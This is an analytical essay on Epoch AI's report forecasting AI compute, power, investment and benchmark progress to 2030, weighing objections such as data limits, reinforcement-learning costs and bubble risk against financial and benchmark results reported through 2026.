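# Epoch AI's report "What will AI look like in 2030?" and the objections to it

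## The report and its method of extrapolating trends

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop up to the end of the decade. Epoch AI is a research institute that gathers data on the AI industry, such as how much computing the largest models need and how much power their data centres draw. It published the forecast in September 2025 as a document of about a hundred pages, with a shorter web summary titled *What will AI look like in 2030?* Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the report, which opens with a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect Google DeepMind's position. A company that spends heavily on AI has an interest in the conclusion that the spending will pay off, but outsiders can check much of the evidence because Epoch publishes and updates its data.

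The report's disclaimer refers to "the authors" without naming them. An online bibliography lists David Owen as the only author and dates the report 16 September 2025. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, co-wrote several of the earlier studies that the report cites.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model (build it) or for inference (running the finished model). Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, along with the data, chips, power and money this requires. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models.

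### The argument

Epoch AI's case comes down to four premises:

1. Compute drives AI progress.
2. Compute can keep growing at its recent rate until 2030.
3. Capabilities will follow, at least on tasks where more compute has already brought improvement.
4. Those capabilities will be valuable enough to pay for the compute.

The last premise supports the second, so the argument describes a feedback loop that can also work in reverse. If capabilities disappoint, investors withdraw and compute stops growing. Epoch accepts this and calls investment a key uncertainty.

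Epoch supports its claim that compute drives progress with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten the alternatives by a wide margin. On this view, better algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Data matters too, but developers can increasingly use compute to generate it. This makes the claim somewhat hard to test, since even a clever new algorithm counts as evidence for scaling. Epoch also reports that across many models, training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, with other factors accounting for the rest.

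Epoch forecasts each input by extrapolating its trend. It measures how fast the input has grown, looks into the causes, and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is a specific reason for it to change. Extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. But that is one four-year test, on a trend that held steady. In 2020, keeping up with the trend also didn't require a power station's worth of electricity. The test is therefore little evidence of whether the method can predict a turning point.

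The method also puts the burden on sceptics to name an obstacle. Epoch then asks whether developers could get around it before 2030.

Epoch declines to predict when AI will reach general intelligence, the ability to perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks more compute had brought no improvement by 2025, so there was no trend to extend. No one knows how much compute general intelligence would take, either, or whether it needs new algorithms. Epoch therefore presents its forecast as a minimum, and names automated AI research as one thing that could make progress faster.

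### The forecasts for 2030

| Input | Recent growth per year | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5x | about 10^29 FLOP |
| Training data for language models | 2.7x | growth continues, with less of it human-written text |
| Installed AI chips | 2.3x | 600 million H100-equivalents |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1x | about 10 gigawatts (GW) |

The projected training compute is 1,000 times what the leading models of 2025 used. At its peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s, the largest AI cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years to do that much computation. Only the largest power plants generate ten gigawatts or more. A cluster able to train such a model would cost over $100 billion.

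Epoch AI is less consistent about AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030, which it gives as 1.2%, "2+%" and 2.4% in different places. The 1.2% assumes that AI's energy demand grows about 1.6x a year. The 2.4% comes from starting at 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and doubling every year to reach 640 TWh, out of a world total of 26,300 TWh. Even that may be too low on its own assumption, since 640 is six doublings and 2023 to 2030 is seven years. Epoch's estimate that AI will produce 0.3% of world emissions is based on 124 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to only 310 TWh. With 640 TWh, the share would be nearer 0.7%.

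### Whether the numbers fit together

Training compute cannot keep growing 4–5x a year indefinitely if installed capacity grows only 2.3x a year. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that a single frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it operates, so runs have room to grow faster than the total.

The following calculation, which is not Epoch's, shows how much room there is. It assumes that the length of runs and chip utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, stay constant. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and capacity grows by a factor of 2.3, a run's share of capacity after five years is 2.5% × (*g* ÷ 2.3)^5.

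| Growth in training compute | Share of capacity, if capacity grows 2.3x a year | Share of capacity, if capacity grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 40% | 11% |
| 4.5x | 72% | 19% |
| 5x | 121% | 32% |

Epoch also expects at least half of the 2030 capacity to serve inference. At 4x growth, the two forecasts are compatible if rival developers' training runs and all developers' experiments fit into the remaining 10%. At 4.5x the forecasts conflict, and at 5x the training run alone would need more chips than would exist in 2030.

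A training run needs this share of the world's chips only while it lasts. Recent frontier runs have lasted around two months, so a run on 72% of the world's chips would use 12% of a year's capacity. A developer could also train more slowly, since 121% of capacity for two months is the same amount of compute as 40% for six. However, Epoch doubts that runs will get much longer, because a model that takes too long to train risks being obsolete by the time it is released. Inference for customers also takes up chips all year round.

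Ownership is a tighter constraint, because one developer would need the use of all those chips. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. If the stock kept tripling every year, the conflict would largely disappear, as the right-hand column shows.

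The forecast of 10^29 FLOP is much easier to accommodate than the growth rates are. A thousandfold increase to 10^29 implies a starting point of 10^26 FLOP, which xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass, in February 2025. But Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. From there 10^29 is only a 200-fold increase, or 2.9x a year for five years. An H100 running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s does about 2×10^21 FLOP in two months, so a two-month run of 10^29 FLOP would take some 48 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the projected 600 million.

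According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. If power grows 2.1x a year, as forecast, and training runs stay the same length, compute grows 2.9x a year. This again is consistent with the 2030 levels, but it is well below the 4–5x annual growth quoted alongside them. Much of the rest of the historical growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to training time, and warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening and developers do not add chips faster to compensate.

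### Objections and Epoch's replies

The most familiar objection is that scaling is "hitting a wall", which can mean several things. The strongest version is that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts the next piece of a text, will break down. Epoch AI finds little public evidence of this. A milder version is that the laws still hold but performance on useful tasks falls short of expectations, as journalists have reported, citing researchers at the leading labs. Epoch cites GPT-4.5, one of the first models beyond the scale of GPT-4, as a counterexample. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, while a tenfold increase in compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19%, respectively. Others mean only that scaling is getting harder to supply and pay for. Epoch agrees,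 but disputes that any of these obstacles will clearly limit scaling before 2030.

Two scores from one model are weak evidence, and Grok 4 raises doubts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame a lack of algorithmic improvements. If they are right, Grok 4 does not contradict scaling laws, but it does weaken the premise that compute is what limits progress.

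The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more specific worry in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning model, o1, to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training, but once RL costs as much as the rest of training, scaling it up further multiplies the total cost.

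Epoch's report came out before Ord's essay and doesn't directly reply to it. It observes that more RL compute improves reasoning models, and cites reports that post-training, the stage that includes RL, could soon match pretraining in compute. That is roughly where Ord would expect the easy gains to end. They had not visibly ended by November 2026. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), an index that combines many benchmarks has risen a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index cannot separate the effect of RL from that of better algorithms or heavier use of inference, so it doesn't refute Ord's estimate, but it does suggest that developers have found other ways to keep improving their models.

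Epoch AI concedes more about data than about any other obstacle. It puts the stock of public human-written text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and thinks training runs could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. According to the web summary, however, the text will last until at least 2027. Epoch sees two substitutes for this text. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, although models were still weaker at using them. Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, looks more promising. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek started from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

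The reply works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In other subjects a second model has to judge the answer, and Epoch admits that models may be unable to generate data for abilities outside what they have learned. Epoch concludes that a data bottleneck is hard to rule out but seems surmountable. That seems to me about right for checkable subjects and optimistic for the rest.

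Epoch AI expects no power bottleneck before 2028 and thinks the problem can be solved after that. Developers can add supply quickly with solar panels and batteries or with off-grid gas generators, and they can spread one training run over several sites. However, the full report says that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that all the AI chips in the world drew a little over 10 GW in January 2026. The report forecasts that a single training run will draw that much in 2030.

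Construction since then suggests that training runs will have to be spread over several sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By November the record was about 1.037 gigawatts (GW), held by the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest site on Epoch's September list of future record-holders should reach about 2.3 GW in May 2028, compared with the 3.6 GW that continued doubling would give by then.

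The remaining objection is that companies will move their compute from training to inference. Epoch AI replies that the two are partly interchangeable, because a better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality. For example, a lab might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training cuts the inference needed by nine-tenths, the lab can get the same output with 10 units of each, which reduces its total from 101 to 20. A lab that wants to save money will therefore keep the two at similar levels.

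OpenAI's figures appear to fit the balance that Epoch describes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows the company's 2025 compute divided about evenly between inference and research and development. But in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the balance can hold even if the largest runs stop growing. Demand is also pulling compute towards inference. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. Better hardware has relieved some of that pressure. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records for November 2026.

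### Growth measured in 2026

Chip sales are on course to match the forecast. Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.3x a year would bring the total to about 560 million at the end of 2029. The compute of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

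Single data centres have grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest site's capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year, though with only ten data points the plausible range is 2.3x to 5.1x. The largest site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch did not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, and then expected growth to return to the trend.

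The evidence on training runs themselves is poor. Epoch AI still reports that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, some developer would have finished a run of about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch's published figures include no such run. One may exist, since companies rarely disclose their training compute and Epoch has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Either way, the 5x figure mostly describes the years before the forecast, so it does little to test it.

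The best case for a slowdown late in the decade comes from You, a member of Epoch's own staff, who points out that OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year while the world's stock triples. Suppose, as You does, that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and that these growth rates continue. The two companies would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Three years of growth at 4x a year multiply compute by 64, compared with about 16 at 2.5x. You does not expect progress to stop at that point, since chips will keep improving and the stock can grow for years even on flat spending. But to stay at 4x, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which You considers feasible only if AI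 has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

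## Investment, revenue and the risk of a bubble

The cost figures in Epoch AI's forecast describe two different things, the price of a training cluster and the cost of one model.

The full report projects that the hardware for a leading training run in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025. Epoch AI's web summary gives the cost as "over $100B". The same trend can produce either figure, depending on the starting cost. The cost of the hardware in the largest clusters has grown 1.9x per year, or about 25x over five years, so it would reach $200 billion from about $8 billion, or $100 billion from about $4 billion.

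The amortised cost of a model is the part of the hardware's price that its training uses up. Epoch puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and billions by 2030. If a $200 billion cluster lasts four years, a two-month training run uses one twenty-fourth of its life, which is worth about $8 billion. A developer whose model disappoints therefore loses about $8 billion rather than $200 billion, if the developer or someone else still has a use for the cluster.

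The cluster figure may be low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a May 2026 estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, the ten gigawatts Epoch forecasts for the largest training run would cost $380 billion, although this includes buildings and power equipment as well as computing hardware.

### Why Epoch expects investors to pay

Epoch's main evidence is revenue. The leading AI developers were earning billions of dollars a year by 2025, and their revenue had been growing about 3x a year. A few more years of that growth would bring in hundreds of billions, enough to match the price of the cluster. The money would also arrive along the way, so investors could check that each round of spending had paid off before committing to a larger one.

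The comparison with a single cluster is the weak point, because rival developers each need their own and all of them also have to pay for inference and staff. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend the price of Epoch's 2030 cluster every three months. Not all of this spending is for frontier AI, but revenue could match Epoch's forecast and still fall well short of what the industry spends.

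Epoch also infers investors' expectations from Nvidia's share price. In 2025 the shares were expensive relative to Nvidia's earnings, which makes sense if buyers expect the earnings to grow. Citing a 2024 analysis by Benjamin Todd, Epoch calculates that Nvidia's annual revenue would have to reach about $200 billion to justify the price at existing profit margins. Nvidia's customers would then have to sell more than that amount in AI services each year to cover both their payments to Nvidia and their other costs.

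But a share price only reflects what investors believe, so it can't show whether they are right. The $200 billion figure was also out of date almost immediately. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That implies revenue of about $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, an annual rate of $228 billion. This is good evidence that spending on compute has kept growing, but not that the buyers will earn the money back, because Nvidia's revenue is what they spent.

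### What automated work would be worth

Epoch AI estimates what AI could eventually earn by treating the economy as a fixed set of tasks. About 34% of US work tasks can be done remotely, and Epoch uses these as a stand-in for the tasks that AI could speed up. Doubling output would raise GDP by 1–2% if it happened in a tenth of these tasks, and by 6–10% if it happened in half of them (one caption gives 7–10%). A 10% improvement in half of them would raise GDP by about 1%.

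The gains are smaller than the share of tasks might suggest because tasks complement one another. In Epoch's example, a software company that doubles its engineering work but does no more selling is unlikely to double its revenue, because sales become the bottleneck.

A standard model of this kind, which may differ from Epoch's in detail, gives similar numbers. Suppose AI doubles output in a share *s* of equally important tasks. Effective labour then rises from 1 to

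L = [(1 − s) + s × 2^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is 1 if tasks are perfect substitutes and negative if they are strong complements. GDP rises to L^0.6, if labour earns 60% of national income and the stock of capital stays the same.

| AI doubles output in | Share of all tasks | GDP gain, perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | GDP gain, strong complements (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of remote tasks | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
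| half of remote tasks | 17% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

If tasks are strong complements, the gain would stop at about 12% even if AI did unlimited work on half of all remote tasks, because the other 83% of all tasks would limit it.

Critics of such estimates often raise the Baumol effect. When productivity rises in one part of the economy, the other parts have to raise wages to keep their workers, so they take up a growing share of spending. Epoch replies that its model already includes this, since work that AI can't do becomes more valuable as automated work becomes abundant. That seems right, but the model leaves out Engel effects, in which people spend their extra income on things that AI has not made cheaper. Epoch cites an estimate that the Baumol and Engel effects together reduced US growth by about a quarter between 1948 and 2014. Reducing the estimated gain by the full quarter would count the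 Baumol effect twice, but would still leave a gain of 0.75–1.5% in the more modest case.

Epoch's claim that such a gain is worth "trillions" is more doubtful. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so 1–2% of it is one or two trillion, but only if the whole world gains the same percentage as the United States. Epoch accepts that poorer countries probably have less remote work. The gain in the United States alone would be roughly $330–660 billion. AI companies would also have to share the gain with their customers, who have no reason to pay the full value of the extra output.

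The larger gap is that the model gives no date for the gain, which is the same whether companies adopt AI by 2030 or by 2050. The date matters to investors. For someone who wants a 10% annual return, a dollar that arrives ten years late is worth 39 cents. Epoch thinks the gains could come as soon as 2030 because projected AI revenues are about as large as a 1–2% rise in GDP, but it concedes that spending could outpace any effect on output.

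### The case that it is a bubble

A bubble is a period in which investment and asset prices run far ahead of the returns that could justify them. Critics who warn of one are mostly responding to the AI boom in general rather than to Epoch's report. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* addresses Epoch's work more directly, contrasting its own focus on economic inputs with Epoch's work on technical inputs such as power and chips. It examines whether revenue will catch up before the capital available for AI runs out, and finds it plausible that AI companies will hit serious economic limits before 2033.

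Critics first point to how much of the companies' cash the spending takes up. According to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, Goldman Sachs analysts Ben Snider and Ryan Hammond found that capital spending was on course to take about 92% of the big cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, a higher share than during the dot-com boom. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use savings or raise outside money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon sold bonds.

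Some of the financing is circular. Suppliers guarantee the debts of the AI companies that use their chips, so part of the demand for those chips depends on the suppliers' credit. If the AI companies failed, the suppliers would lose the sales and have to pay the debts.

The equipment also becomes outdated quickly. By Epoch's figures, the computing performance that a dollar buys grows 30% a year, so a chip bought five years from now will offer 3.7 times as much for the money. Owners have to earn back the price of their chips before newer ones make them uncompetitive. In *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the technology companies' results, 王 (2026) warns that the companies may have to write down their equipment if hardware improves faster than they expect.

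Finally, an AI developer's profits depend on its next model. Each model may earn more than it cost to train, but rivals soon offer a similar one at a lower price, so the developer has to spend several times as much on a successor. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones. If a much larger model fails to win customers, its developer still owes payments that it planned when it expected growth.

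Some of these concerns are mainstream. 王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P Global expects six of the largest builders to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. The agency is also watching for overcapacity and for contracts that act like debt.

### Share prices and compute spending

Epoch's forecast is about compute, so a crash in share prices would matter only if it cut spending. The share price falls of October 2026 did not reduce planned spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall ever, after the company reported negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending). Alphabet kept its July plan to spend $195–205 billion on capital investment that year. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes a similar fall at Meta, which nonetheless raised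 the bottom of its planned range by $5 billion. Microsoft did cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

That independence may not last. A company can ignore its share price for a while if it pays for data centres out of its own cash, but not if it has to sell shares or bonds.

Compute growth could also stall without a crash. Epoch describes a future in which capabilities stop improving much and companies make their money by running models similar to existing ones at lower cost. AI would then be profitable, but the forecast for training compute would be wrong.

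### Epoch's reply and the dot-com comparison

Epoch AI replies that developers could stop investing, but that there was little sign of this in 2025. Companies' spending plans were already consistent with continued scaling until 2028. Epoch adds that investment could even accelerate. In one simplified economic model it cites, where a large enough training run can automate all work, the optimal level of AI investment quickly exceeds a tenth of world GDP.

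Epoch argues that investment can come years before the returns. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999. Online sales reached a similar level around 2010, even though the dot-com bubble had burst in 2000. Epoch concludes that if AI becomes capable enough, "decades" is a pessimistic upper bound on the wait for returns.

This is a reasonable argument that AI will eventually be valuable, but a poor one that compute will keep growing until 2030. Companies can have sales without making profits, and other companies' sales in 2010 did not repay investors who lost their money in 2000. AI chips bought in 2026 will also be long obsolete by 2036. Most importantly, Epoch's forecast depends on spending rising throughout the decade, so a crash followed by a ten-year recovery would make it wrong even if the technology later did well.

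### The accounts for 2026

Epoch's revenue forecast has so far been too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Growth of 3x a year would have brought it to only about $38 billion by then.

The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also be slowing. The two companies nearly doubled their revenue in the first three months of 2026, then took about four months to double it again. But an earlier Epoch AI article called revenue extrapolation "aggressive" and noted that both companies expected slower growth in 2026, and their growth sped up instead.

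Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show whether such sales can be profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, which is still equivalent to 4.7x a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

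Anthropic mainly blames the loss on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. This is the opposite of what one would expect in a bubble, because a company that had overbuilt would have idle chips, and Anthropic had too few. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticised the industry's bigger spenders in December 2025. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim quotes Amodei's remark that some of them were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and argues that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand.

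Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that the industry as a whole wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of planned capital spending. Epoch AI estimated in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Ageing chips were evidently not losing their value yet, though they might when supply catches up.

Anthropic's compute spending has also fallen relative to its revenue. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published in the AI critic Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that Anthropic spent more than its entire estimated revenue on Amazon's cloud in 2025 up to September. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimate, compute and infrastructure cost the company just under 60% of its revenue, or almost $10 billion. But that spending is growing 4x a year and revenue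 4.7x, so at those rates revenue growth can't slow much further without falling behind. Price cuts and discounts have already cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between one quarter and the next.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, about a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, it could make those payments even if revenue stopped growing. Its ability to pay the remaining $825 billion depends on growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments that the total excludes.

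The accounts of the companies that build the data centres give the sceptics better evidence. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of them was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow only 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. That quarter Amazon's free cash flow was −$33.5 billion, Alphabet's −$9.1 billion and Meta's −$2.1 billion, while Microsoft's was $18.6 billion. Epoch had projected from trend lines that Alphabet's free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. Alphabet's would have turned negative later without a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and a build-up of chip inventory.

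Demand for cloud computing is growing fast. Cloud revenue rose 39% in a year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Microsoft's order book grew 73%, to $677 billion. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so some of this demand depends on those two companies' finances.

Across the industry, revenue is still well below capital spending. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, when capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, a trillion dollars' worth has to bring in $200 billion a year just to recover its cost, before electricity and interest. Buildings last longer than that, and some of the chips make money by choosing advertisements. Even so, the existing revenue wouldn't pay for one year's construction, and companies plan to build more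 the next year.

### Whether lenders will cover the gap

Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose authors speak for themselves rather than for the institute.

The largest deal shows how a company can obtain far more hardware than it could afford to buy. A separate company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If the payments stop, the chip company Broadcom, which benefits from the purchase, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the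 debt. Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year when it announced this expansion, so the deal shows that lenders will finance growth that has not happened yet. But they were less willing to rely on Anthropic alone. Broadcom supports all but $4.5 billion (13%) of the chip debt, and lenders demanded 8.5% interest on the unsupported part, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, partly because the unsupported debt is repaid last.

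Broadcom and its financial partners intend to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take roughly $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same proportion, it would be guaranteeing about $600 billion, less whatever its customers had already repaid. Lenders would be relying on Broadcom to pay out in a slump that would also reduce its chip sales.

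## From benchmark scores to work in science and the economy

Lenders and investors will get their money back only if AI does work that customers will pay for. Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to forecast what models will be able to do, then considers how much of this will reach laboratories and offices by 2030. It focuses on four research fields: software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Epoch accepts that automating ordinary work may be worth more in the short run, but research has better benchmarks.

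### How Epoch extrapolates a score

For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps only the models that probably held the record when they came out. It rescales their scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ 75 = 60%. Epoch then fits an S-shaped curve to the scores over time. The standard curve of this kind is

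p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *p* is the rescaled score, *t* is the date, *m* is the date when the score reaches one half, and *k* sets the speed of improvement. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every year. Going from 70% to 95% therefore takes about two and a half times as long as going from 50% to 70%.

Epoch's curves for forecasting benchmark scores use time as their only input, even though Epoch argues that compute drives progress. Each forecast therefore assumes that everything that raised scores in the past will keep growing as before. If compute growth slows after 2027, the curves will not account for it. Epoch draws 90% prediction bands around the curves and warns that the real uncertainty is larger.

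The method also cannot forecast progress on tasks where AI had advanced little by 2025, such as proving a substantive new theorem without human help. Some tasks, such as building a new database from a general description of what it should do, had no thorough benchmark.

### The forecasts and what happened

| Benchmark | What it tests | Epoch's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real faults in software | solved in 2026 |
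| RE-Bench | research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours | solved in 2027 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics up to expert level, with answers a computer can check | solved as early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | solved in the next few years |
| ProtocolQA | open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | solved by 2030, with large uncertainty |

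The SWE-bench forecast was about right. The record was around 70% when Epoch wrote, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. By then, though, the scores had become much less reliable as a measure of ability. OpenAI had stopped reporting them in February, after finding faulty tests in most of the hard problems it checked and signs that models had seen solutions in training. Newer tests are more demanding. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with the evaluation organisation METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks at a time. The best model had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

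Epoch's forecast for mathematics was too cautious. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the benchmark's hardest tier. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% on that tier, and Epoch declared it saturated.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, which would be a reason for suspicion if its models did better on those. Epoch AI's published results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no consistent advantage. In the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant.

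The benchmark's answers were a bigger problem. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. A model that answered everything correctly might have scored as little as 58% on that version, so a curve rising to 100% had the wrong maximum. Epoch had acknowledged that benchmarks contain errors but expected them to have little effect on its fits, because most scores were well below the maximum.

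Epoch's largest miss was on mathematical proof, a task for which it had no curve to extrapolate. Its report called it plausible that AI would prove substantive results on its own before 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI. Epoch presents its forecast as a minimum, so these results don't contradict it, but anyone who used the forecast to plan for AI's effect on mathematics would have been badly unprepared.

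Models still can't solve open problems on demand. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The Navier–Stokes result required a much larger effort.

Epoch also expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proofs, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

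For molecular biology, Epoch AI distinguishes specialised tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, from general assistants that search papers and answer questions. Its 2025 examples of designing proteins to bind to a chosen target came from specialised tools. A year later, a general model could do some of this too. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins shaped by GPT-6.2 (11%) bound to their targets. Because most did not bind, someone still has to make and test the proteins.

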